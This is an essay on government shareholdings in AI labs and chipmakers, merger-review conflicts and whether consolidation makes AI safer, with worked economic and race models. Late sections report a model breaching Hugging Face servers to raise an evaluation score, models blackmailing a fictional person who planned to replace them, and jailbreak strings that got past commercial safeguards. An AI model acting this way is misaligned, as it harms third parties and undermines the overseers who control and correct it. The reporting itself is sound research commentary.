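On paper, the Commerce Department is a more passive owner of Intel than the Treasury was of General Motors, but the terms of its stake still affect mergers. If Intel's board agreed to merge with another chipmaker, the department would normally have to vote for the deal while the FTC or the Justice Department was still deciding whether to oppose it.

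The government also received a warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which manufactures chips. Officials probably meant this to discourage Intel from selling the foundry, because issuing new shares at a low price would hurt the other shareholders. But if a sale went ahead, the warrant would be worth roughly $8 billion to the government at the early November share price of about $55. An agency reviewing a bid for the foundry would therefore be working for a government with a strategic reason to oppose the deal and a large financial reason to allow it.

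*'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) relays *WIRED*'s account of court documents from a shareholder lawsuit, which give some idea of how the government obtained the shares. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's chief financial officer against "thinking that this is a negotiation" and urged Intel to consider how useful the administration's support could be, for example with customers. The board's minutes describe the economic terms as unattractive in their current form, and the directors approved the deal two days later. The shareholder calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A federal judge will hear the case on 10 December.

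Shapiro's point about customers proved relevant. Lutnick had asked the heads of other technology companies, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to consider Intel for their chips, according to a *New York Times* report that Patterson and Mallaby discuss in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations. In June 2026 Trump said that Apple would work with Intel on chips made in the United States, and Intel's shares reached their peak. In Rami and Griffin (2026), *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns*, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies says that investors in companies with a government stake believe they have "a customer and a spokesperson in the government".

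The administration would have a national-security reason to want Intel to succeed even if it owned no shares, because the country depends heavily on chips from Taiwan. None of this evidence concerns the antitrust agencies, and no public record suggests that they have treated Intel differently. The evidence does show that officials have helped the company in other ways despite the government's promise to be a passive shareholder.

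Patterson and Mallaby put the government's portfolio at 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion, spread across several departments. It includes stakes in nine quantum-computing developers, among them IBM, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The deal most like a merger review involves Trilogy Metals, a Canadian exploration company. In October 2025 the government agreed to take 10% of Trilogy in a deal that also approved a road in Alaska the company needed to reach its mining claims. Trilogy's shares rose from $2.09 to a high of $10.60 within days, but had fallen to $3.62 by late August 2026. The government may have had good reasons to approve the road, but it agreed to become a shareholder and raised the value of the shares in the same transaction.

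### Foreign states as investors

Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in domestic AI start-ups and reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI. In June Canada announced that it would take equity in its most promising AI companies to create "national champions", as Bloomberg Government's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026) reported. Both governments are mainly interested in smaller companies, but a merger decision could still affect their investments, most obviously if a large American lab wanted to buy a start-up that one of them had invested in.

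The largest known state investments in a frontier developer come from Asia and the Gulf. Zawya reports that the Qatar Investment Authority joined three successive funding rounds for Anthropic, in September 2025 and in February and May 2026. GIC, one of Singapore's state funds, says it co-led the May round (GIC, 2026), which also included Singapore-owned Temasek and MGX of Abu Dhabi. MGX is also a partner in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre venture, so Abu Dhabi has a financial interest in the success of two competing labs.

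Foreign state investors such as Qatar do not create a conflict of interest in an American merger review, because they cannot instruct or dismiss the officials who conduct it. Singapore has its own merger authority, which could in principle examine a deal involving Anthropic but has little power to stop a merger of American companies. In China, the state that would review a merger often holds shares in the companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that government-backed venture funds have invested in Chinese AI companies for more than a decade, often with rights to take part in decisions.

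### Which shares, and which way they pull

A government that owns part of an AI lab may favor or oppose a merger, depending on which company it has a stake in.

A government has the clearest reason to approve a merger when it owns shares in the company being bought. Buyers usually have to offer more than the market price, and a 25% premium on a 5% stake worth $42.6 billion would bring in about $10.7 billion. Owning shares in the buyer gives it a weaker reason, because buyers often overpay. It might even be glad if its reviewers stopped an expensive deal.

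If the government owned shares in a rival of the merging companies, its financial interest would be almost the opposite of what the law requires. Like an official who owns a competitor's shares, it would gain from a merger that raised prices across the market and lose from one that made the combined company's products cheaper or better. The government would be in this position if OpenAI donated shares and no other lab did. Reviewers would then have to judge a merger between, say, Anthropic and a smaller lab on behalf of a government that owned part of their main competitor. A strategist at io.net, a cloud company, told Axios that the stake would hurt competition between the labs by giving one of them a government stamp of approval.

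Under Altman's proposal, every lab would give the government the same percentage stake, so the government would have no financial reason to prefer one lab to another. But a part-owner of the whole industry gains whenever the industry's total profit rises, and the simplest way to raise that profit is to have fewer competitors, which hurts customers.

The government is also one of those customers. Agencies that buy AI models want low prices and several suppliers, so the government has reason to oppose a merger that raises prices. That reason is stronger the more the government buys, but the officials who feel it are those who manage budgets, and they seldom work for the department that holds the shares. A government with a stake in one supplier may also stop considering others. Mallaby suspects that Altman offered the shares partly because investors would assume that government contracts would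 follow.

The fund's incentive to favor a merger also depends on what else it owns. OpenAI's paper suggests that the Public Wealth Fund could invest both in AI companies and in the wider set of companies that use AI. If a merger helped the labs but hurt their customers, such a fund would lose on its shares in the customers some of what it gained on its shares in the labs. If it owned the same fraction of every lab and every company that bought from them, it would have no reason to want a merger that hurt buyers more than it helped sellers. Nobody has proposed a fund that balanced, though, and one holding only donated AI shares would be far from balanced.

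### A worked example

A simple model can show how strong the bias would have to be to change a decision. The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for the AI industry.

Suppose four identical companies sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 1 − Q, where Q is the total amount they sell. Each company chooses how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given. If the others sell R in total, a company selling q earns q(1 − q − R), which is highest when q = (1 − R)/2. With n identical companies, each sells 1/(n + 1), the price is 1/(n + 1), and each earns 1/(n + 1)².

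| | Four companies | Three companies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Profit of each company | 0.04 | 0.0625 | +0.0225 |
| Profit of the whole industry | 0.16 | 0.1875 | +0.0275 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.32 | 0.28125 | −0.03875 |
| Total surplus | 0.48 | 0.46875 | −0.01125 |

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus profit. When two of the four companies merge, sellers gain 0.0275 in profit and buyers lose 0.03875 in consumer surplus, so a reviewer who cared only about total surplus would block the deal.

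Now suppose that the state owns a share s of every company and that the reviewer gives the state's gain an extra weight w, on top of counting it in total surplus like anyone else's. An unbiased reviewer has w = 0. A reviewer with w = 1 counts each dollar of the state's gain twice. The reviewer approves the merger if

w × s × 0.0275 > 0.01125

which means that w × s must exceed about 0.41. With a 5% stake, w has to be more than about 8. With a 50% stake, a weight of about 0.8 is enough.

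A weight of 8 is hard to justify on financial grounds. An honest official might count a dollar of public revenue as worth a little more than a dollar, since taxes discourage some work and investment. American budget guidance from 1992 put that cost at 25 cents for each dollar raised, which suggests a weight of about 0.25. That weight would not change the decision, even with a 50% stake.

The American test raises the required weight further, because it is based on harm to competition and does not count higher company profits as a benefit in themselves. If the reviewer started from consumer surplus alone, the weight would have to exceed about 28 at a 5% stake and 2.8 at a 50% stake.

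In the example, the two merging companies together earn 0.08 before the merger and only 0.0625 after it, because their rivals expand when the merged company cuts back. Their own shareholders would therefore have no reason to propose the deal. Rivals would welcome it, but they cannot make two other companies merge. An owner of the whole industry would want the merger and, with enough votes, might be able to bring it about.

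Real companies merge because they expect to gain, and labs could save a lot by training one set of models instead of two. Suppose each lab also spends 0.03 on training, and a merged lab spends this only once. The merging pair's profit then rises from 0.02 to 0.0325, so their shareholders would propose the merger. Total surplus also rises, by 0.01875, because the saving is larger than the harm. Customers still pay 0.25 instead of 0.20, so a reviewer who looked only at customers would block the merger.

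The table shows how much weight a reviewer of this kind would have to give the state's financial interest to approve a merger, assuming the state held 5% of the companies named.

| What the state owns 5% of | Change in those companies' profit, without savings | Change in profit, with savings | Weight needed to approve, with savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both merging labs | −0.0175 | +0.0125 | 62 |
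| One rival lab | +0.0225 | +0.0225 | 34 |
| All four labs | +0.0275 | +0.0575 | 13 |

Shares in the whole industry create the strongest temptation in both versions, although the government would then be treating every lab equally.

The model can also include the government's purchases. Suppose the government buys a fraction g of everything the labs sell and bears the same fraction of the buyers' loss. In the version without savings, it loses 0.03875g as a customer and gains 0.0275s as an owner. These cancel out when g is about 0.7 times s. A government that owned 5% of every lab would be worse off after the merger if it bought more than about 3.5% of their output. If it owned 50%, it would be worse off only if it bought more than about 35%.

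The model leaves out much of what makes AI unusual. The labs sell different products, compete as much on quality as on price, and mostly lose money, and a merger might change how fast they improve. Different assumptions would change the numbers, but a reviewer's decision would still depend on w × s, because a small stake can do as much harm as a large one if the people in charge care enough about it.

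### The dispute over common ownership

Economists disagree about whether common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in competing companies, weakens competition even without a merger. The best-known evidence comes from airlines, where the same few fund managers hold large stakes in most of the big American carriers. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that tickets on the average US route cost 3 to 7% more than they would have if the airlines had had separate owners. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this in 2022. The standard measure of common ownership combines ownership data with the airlines' market shares, and they found that the market shares accounted for the link with prices.

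Critics also find it hard to see how a fund manager with 5% of a company's shares would get its executives to compete less hard against rivals in which the fund also owns shares.

In theory, though, a small change in how managers weigh rivals' profits could do as much harm as the merger, without giving any authority a merger to review. If the four companies in the example stay separate, but each manager values a dollar of a rival's profit at one ninth of a dollar of her own, the price reaches 0.25, the same as after the merger.

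Whether a 5% stake could produce a fraction of one ninth depends on how managers weigh shareholders' interests, which is unsettled. The usual formula assumes they do so in proportion to votes. If the government held 5% of every lab and each lab had a different investor holding the other 95%, the fraction would be about 0.003. If tens of thousands of small shareholders held the other 95%, the formula would give a fraction close to one, because each of them would have a tiny share of the votes. A stake like the one in Intel, where the government has promised to vote with the board, might have no effect.

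*AI*, from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, applies the idea to the labs. It argues that government directors on the boards of competing labs would have a reason to manage the industry as a whole instead of helping one company beat another. It compares this to section 8 of the Clayton Act, which forbids one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. Even if the government appointed a different person to each board, the Forum argues, they would all represent the same owner. Section 8 may not bind the government anyway, since the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the antitrust laws did not apply to the US Postal Service because it was part of the government.

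The Forum argues from incentives and offers no data. It also assumes that a government wants what an investment fund wants, whereas Sanders has said that the government should use its votes and board seats to "block decisions that hurt our citizens", which could include a merger that raised prices. In the example's terms, his bill gives the state a large s in the hope that officials will have a w near zero. Each president would appoint different people, so w could be near zero under one administration and higher under the next. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, has opposed government stakes partly because of what a Democratic administration might do with them, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*.

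The Sanders bill could also weaken merger review through an exemption from the filing rules. A fund with half the votes in two labs would be in much the same position as Musk, whose control of SpaceX and xAI apparently let them merge without filing. The rules do not count the United States itself as a controlling owner, so the exemption would probably not cover shares that a department held directly. But it might cover a fund that Congress set up as a commercial corporation, and two labs half owned by the government could then merge without notifying it.

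### Is the money too small to matter?

The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth a little over two days of that spending, and a merger that raised the stake's value by a tenth would produce a paper gain equal to about five hours of it. A president seems very unlikely to distort merger policy for that amount.

A stronger version of this objection is that the 21% federal corporate tax already gives the government a claim on the labs' future profits about four times as large as the proposed 5% stake. Adding 5% of what remains after tax would raise its total share to about 25%. If a share in the whole industry's profits were enough to corrupt a merger review, corporate tax should already have done so in every industry.

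On financial grounds, this argument seems right for a small stake in every lab. It is weaker for a stake in one lab, because taxes give the government no reason to prefer that lab to its rivals. It fails for the Sanders fund, which would be worth about a year of federal spending. A merger that raised the fund's value by 1% would add $70 billion.

The comparison with tax also wrongly assumes that officials treat all public money alike. Labs that lose money pay little income tax, and any tax on their eventual profits will arrive years from now in a total that nobody breaks down by company. A shareholding has a price every day, which allowed journalists to report changes in the value of the government's Intel stake. Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026) reported a value of $36 billion in April. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip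 Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the stake was worth about $61 billion by 22 June and about $24 billion by early November.

### Do the reviewers ever see it?

The lawyers and economists who examine a merger would receive nothing from a government fund. Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds, notes that income from the government's current shareholdings goes back to the government and isn't earmarked for any particular use. A staff economist at the FTC gains no more from it than any other citizen.

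A review can still be conflicted if the people who can direct or dismiss the staff care about the shares. But the stake would change a decision only if the official in charge of it wanted the merger and persuaded the president or a senior colleague to pressure the agency, and the agency gave in. Any of them might refuse. The evidence on telephone regulators in the previous section suggests that such pressure sometimes works, and the Juniper settlement shows that senior Justice Department officials can take a case away from the specialists.

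A government stake could influence regulation more directly if one official handled both, and that has nearly happened at the Commerce Department. Lutnick has negotiated several of the government's stakes and had his own plan for shares in AI companies. In June Trump also put him in charge of export controls on Anthropic's most capable models, which the department imposed that month and lifted on 1 July. Semafor's reporter speculated that the controls might become a step towards a stake. There is no evidence that Lutnick connected the two, and Anthropic had not agreed to give the government anything. But a company in that position might reasonably wonder whether donating shares would help. Other agencies review mergers, so any influence a lab gained over a merger decision this way would be less direct.

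### Credit for a rising fund

A president can get as much political credit from a 2% stake in a company as from a larger one. On the day Intel's directors approved the deal that gave the government its stake, Trump announced on social media that the United States had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion. He later said, with Intel in mind, that he "should be a stockbroker".

The effect could be stronger if the fund paid voters directly. Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money, has sent residents a payment every year since 1982. The payment peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and was $1,200 in 2026. A president who blocked a merger between two labs held by a similar national fund would lower the value of something every household owned. At least at first, the fund would have to sell AI shares to make its payments. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute,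 a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he does not expect normal dividends from these companies for a very long time. The payments would therefore depend heavily on share prices, which react to merger news within minutes.

A weight of 8 or even 28 could make sense politically, though not financially. In the example with a 5% stake, customers lose 28 times as much as the state gains. But the loss is spread over millions of buyers who will never know what they would have paid without the merger, while the gain is a single figure that a president can announce at a rally. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who opposes such stakes, warned in The Financial Express that the government would become "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off" than on protecting the public.

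Politicians can also win credit by standing up to large companies, and labs are unpopular enough that blocking a merger might win more votes than a rising fund would. The threat of a congressional investigation may also discourage favouritism. Rami and Griffin reported in August that Democrats were preparing to investigate companies with ties to the administration if they won a chamber of Congress in the midterm elections. The balance between these pressures probably depends on the moment, and especially on whether share prices are rising or falling.

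A government stake matters most when share prices are falling. Lichtenberg reported that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. Mallaby thinks OpenAI offered the government a stake because its finances were weak and government backing would reassure investors, though his co-host Patterson doubted it. If a lab in the government's fund ran short of money, the quickest way to save the value of the government's shares would be to let a richer rival buy the lab. Antitrust law lets reviewers accept an otherwise unlawful merger if the company is about to fail and nobody less threatening to competition wants to buy it. Reviewers have to judge from forecasts whether the company is about to fail, and a government that had boasted about its shares would have a strong reason to believe the most pessimistic forecast.

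## Whether fewer, larger developers would be safer

An official who wanted a merger because of the government's shares could publicly offer the more respectable argument that having fewer AI developers would be safer. Many people with no financial stake believe this, and if they are right, a biased approval might happen to do some good. But nobody can measure the risks well, so officials could use the argument to justify almost any merger even if it is wrong.

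### The argument for merging

Supporters of consolidation argue that labs with fewer rivals would be under less pressure to rush, that there would be fewer sites to inspect and guard, and that a larger lab would have more money for safety work.

Each lab might prefer that everyone slowed down, but a lab that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the others. The resulting pressure to rush is often called race dynamics. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. A merger avoids this problem by putting the competitors under one management.

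AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a short essay from a research group that studies the future of AI, favours mergers between rival developers but opposes mergers between a developer and its suppliers. If separate companies made the chips, collected the data and trained the models, and none had a competitor, any one of them could slow things down when it became worried. If one company owned the whole chain, no other company in it could do this. By this reasoning, many of the deals described earlier are the wrong kind, because they tie developers to companies that sell computing power. The essay does not discuss prices, though a chain of monopolies would be very expensive for customers.

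The number of labs might also matter because each lab is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose each had an independent 5% chance of building a system that caused a catastrophe. With four labs, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, compared with about 14% for three. But labs that use similar methods will tend to succeed or fail together, so merging them would reduce the risk much less. A merged lab might also train as many risky systems as the two labs did separately.

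The weakest argument is that a merger would free up money for safety. A merged lab would save on training, but its owners could spend the savings on anything. OpenAI had billions of dollars from Microsoft when its head of alignment, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. He said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", as Felstead (2026) recalls in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*.

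### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned the argument about rushing into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The outcome depends only on the winner, whose AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

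A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins safely, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. The cut also makes a victory less safe by d, which costs the team d/n on average. The temptation to cut further disappears when the gain equals the cost, so that

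s = μ / (n × e)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Here an extra team can never make the world safer. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams take every precaution, but four teams choose s = 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster.

The answer changes if each team knows its own capability. A team then chooses s = c / (1 + e(n − 1)), again with a maximum of 1. An extra team still makes every team less careful, but it also tends to raise the capability of the best team, and a more capable team takes more care. The table gives the risk of disaster under these formulas, with e = 0.5.

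| Number of teams | Teams know nothing, μ = 1 | Teams know their own capability, μ = 1 | Teams know their own capability, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 33% | 62% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 4.0% |

In the last column, where capability matters much more than cutting corners, a third team reduces the risk and a fifth increases it. When μ = 1, a third team helps only if e is below 1/7. So in the model, fewer teams are safer when rivals dislike each other and corner-cutting wins races, but not in every case. Oddly, teams also take the most care, and the risk is lowest, when they know nothing about anyone's capability. That is roughly the opposite of a world with public benchmark rankings.

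If every team knows every other team's capability, the number of teams no longer directly affects the risk. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by e, because anything higher would tempt the runner-up to cut its own safety and overtake. The paper does not discuss mergers, but this version suggests that their effect on safety depends heavily on which labs merge. Suppose three labs have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and e is 0.5. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk is 40%. If the two weaker labs merge and reach 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk doubles to 80%. If the leader instead absorbs the weakest lab and reaches 1.0, the risk falls to 20%, although a competition authority would usually worry more about this merger.

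The model assumes a single finish line, a winner who takes everything, and safety work that only slows a team down. Real labs overtake one another every few months, and their customers pay for some kinds of safety. The numbers therefore help show how the forces interact, but they do not estimate the danger from any actual merger.

### Rivals that remain

Merging American labs would not remove their Chinese competitors. In the simplest version of the model, take four American labs and one Chinese lab, with μ = 1 and e = 0.5. Each chooses s = 0.4, so the risk is 60%. Merging the four American labs would leave two teams and no risk. But if the merged American lab and its Chinese rival regarded each other's victory as a disaster, e would rise to 1 and the risk would be 50%. The merger, though far larger than anyone expects, would then reduce the risk by only 10 percentage points.

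Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this extreme case in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI here means AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. They think a single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams within one project can also race and regulation could reduce racing between separate companies.

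They could not tell whether a single project would reduce racing with China. Pooling all the computing power might lengthen the American lead and give the project time to slow down when the most dangerous systems arrived. But China might respond by combining its own labs, and could do so faster. Bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas might also slow a single project. And if the government had created the project to beat China, politicians would find it harder to order a pause, even with a comfortable lead.

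Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, testified that the lead of American models over foreign ones has shrunk from 12 to 18 months to between 4 and 6 months. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports his testimony and attributes part of the change to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. A lab with a four-month lead cannot spend a year on safety tests without losing that lead, however few domestic rivals it has.

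A merged lab might also move faster than either of its parts. Supporters of mergers tend to see this as a benefit or a danger depending on what they fear most. A larger lead gives the lab more time for caution, but faster progress also brings dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving researchers less time to learn how to control them.

Competition can also improve safety. Forethought's researchers point out that rivals have reason to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Customers notice when a chatbot leaks their files or insults them, and they will switch to a better one, but they cannot see whether one model is slightly more likely than another to help someone build a biological weapon. Competition therefore probably helps least with the most serious risks.

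### Inspecting and guarding fewer labs

A government inspector would have less work with only one lab to visit, but would lose the ability to compare labs. If a lab says a safeguard is too expensive or technically impossible, the quickest way to check is to see whether a competitor has built it. Economists call this use of comparisons yardstick regulation, after a theory Andrei Shleifer published in 1985. When two British water companies merge, the law requires the CMA to consider whether the merger would damage the water regulator's ability to compare companies. After Pennon bought Bristol Water in 2021, the CMA accepted undertakings meant to protect those comparisons. No such rule exists for AI, and a reviewer applying the ordinary merger test would have no obvious way to take a regulator's loss of comparisons into account.

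A flaw also spreads further when one company serves more customers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, because so many organisations used the same product. Having separate AI labs offers some protection against this, but less than it would if their models didn't share flaws. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made open models answer harmful requests, then tried the same strings on commercial models. The strings worked in about two thirds of attempts against Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude 2. If only one of those two developers had existed, users would have been either much more or much less exposed, and nobody could have known in advance which.

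Very large companies are also harder to punish. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted failures that had let drug cartels launder money, and the US Justice Department accepted a payment of $1.9 billion instead of prosecuting. Attorney General Eric Holder told senators a few months later that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a criminal charge could hurt the economy. A government that relied on one AI lab for its defence and office software would have similar reasons to hesitate.

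The case for mergers is stronger on security. A thief needs to steal only one frontier model, so a group of labs with similar models is about as secure as the least secure of them. Forethought expects that a single project would be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising would probably keep models away from criminals and weaker states, but they are much less sure that it would stop China. They also note that a government could provide or require strong security at several labs without merging them.

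Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that one project would probably be worse overall than several, mainly because it would concentrate power. They describe their 2024 work as a rough research note and acknowledge that they did not model the trade-off between the risks. Their analysis also concerns a single project created with the government's help, so it applies only loosely to an ordinary merger that reduces five labs to four.

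### What the labs did in 2025 and 2026

Labs have held back models on safety grounds while competing hard. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since 2019, which anyone could download and modify, to run more safety tests. It released the model the following month. In 2026 Anthropic gave a preview version of Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security holes, only to selected partners who used it for defence. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.6. But none of these cases shows a lab accepting a serious competitive loss, because the open-weight delay lasted only weeks, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, and the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

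OpenAI also stopped training for a time after an accident. In a 2026 test, one of its models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the model was trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the breach had forced the pause. OpenAI therefore paused alone despite having many rivals, but only after something had gone wrong.

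Two frontier developers have loosened their written safety commitments, citing the risk from less careful competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards it requires for dangerous models, to say that it might adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, arguing that a pause by careful developers could leave less careful ones in the lead.

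These revisions are the best evidence in AI for the theory that competition erodes safety, because the companies cited their competitors when they made them. But companies also have an interest in blaming competition for changes they would have liked anyway. Even if the companies' explanation is true, the revisions give little support to a typical merger. OpenAI's exception requires only one careless developer, so a merger between two careful labs would leave it in place. Safety seems to depend on the least careful lab near the frontier, so a merger helps only if it removes that lab or brings it under better management.

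Tests have found the same faults in many labs' models. In June 2025 Anthropic researchers tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional office where the model learned that someone planned to replace it and had the means to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%. The scenario left the models few other options, so the rates do not predict ordinary behaviour. The similar results suggest that the fault comes from methods the labs share, in which case a merger would not remove it. In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks, which reliably get round a model's safeguards, in every system it had tested.

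In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) treats the exercise as a precedent for deeper cooperation. In one set of factual tests, OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions, which kept their errors low, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Competitors have the expertise to test each other's models, and a merger between two of them would remove that outside check.

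### Nuclear plants and banks

In the late 1990s many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and local utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that the three largest companies came to control about a third of the country's nuclear capacity. They also found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% rise in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down. They valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year.

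Shorter shutdowns could have meant hurried maintenance. Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) by comparing reactors that were sold with reactors that were not, before and after the sales. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

The reactor sales offer some support for the view that large specialist owners can be both efficient and careful. The comparison with AI is imperfect, however, and the differences mostly make mergers look better than they should. The sales changed a reactor's owner, its incentives and the size of the company running it at the same time, so nobody can attribute the results to size alone. The regulator kept inspectors at every plant and could still compare each reactor with the others, whereas a merged AI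 lab might combine two sets of models into one, leaving fewer to compare. Reactors were also a mature technology, and their owners weren't racing to build something new. Meltdowns are too rare for either study to show whether the chance of one had changed.

Research on banks bears more directly on the claim that profits make firms more cautious. A bank that earns comfortable profits has more to lose by failing, so it should take fewer risks. Michael Keeley found in 1990 that large American banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on uninsured deposits, a sign that investors thought them safer. He argued that growing competition had helped cause a wave of bank failures.

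John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò replied in 2005 that less competition also lets banks charge more for loans, which leads borrowers to take bigger risks to cover the cost and default more often. With Abu Al Jalal, they then examined about 2,500 small rural American banks and a separate sample of banks in 134 countries, and found that banks were more likely to fail where competition was weaker. Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine found in 2006, using data on 69 countries from 1980 to 1997, that banking crises were less likely where a few banks dominated. In the same data, rules that kept out new competitors were associated with more fragile banking systems.

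Concentration and weak competition are evidently different, and the research does not agree on the effect of either. For AI, the idea that a profitable company protects its future probably holds for accidents that would ruin the lab. It is less reassuring about harm that falls mostly on outsiders, because owners can lose no more than they invested. Whether its profits were high or low, a lab would disregard losses beyond that amount.

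### Cooperating without merging

Separate labs could get some of the same safety benefits by working together. Felstead lists joint testing, reports on accidents and near misses, shared computing power for safety research, common technical standards and agreements to pause. Under these arrangements, the labs still compete on price and quality, and they can end the arrangements if they do not work. Separate operators in the nuclear industry have long had a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which teams of experienced staff evaluate one another's plants.

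Cooperation is easier to break than a merger. A lab that has promised to pause can keep training in secret, so the others need a way to check, whereas the management of a merged lab can order a pause. The Frontier Model Forum already helps its members share information, but Just Security notes that they do not include SpaceXAI, the AI business that came out of SpaceX's purchase of xAI, or any start-ups.

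American competition law treats the two routes very differently. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", including agreements to fix prices or limit output, without considering justifications. Sharing test methods or warning a rival about a security hole would normally come under the rule of reason and probably be allowed. An agreement to stop training or releasing models looks much like an agreement to limit output.

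In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme under which labs would test their models for dangerous abilities. If one lab's model failed, that lab and the others would pause similar work until they had dealt with the danger. The proposal had four versions, and Felstead assessed the legal risk of each.

| Version | How the labs come to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
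| Shared auditor | Each lab signs its own contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when one fails | Uncertain; a court might apply the rule of reason |
| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract with each other | High; a court might condemn it outright |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders them to pause | None |

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification and compliance checks, would also prove an illegal agreement. Courts might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering endangered the public. The Court rejected the argument, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic in the case of frontier AI because the dangers are catastrophic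 and fall on people outside the market. But companies would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, and a company that loses a private case pays three times the damages.

Anthropic said in 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. Fortune (2026) reported that on 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI labs, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the means to slow development if that became necessary. Amodei later wrote that some safety conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day his policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

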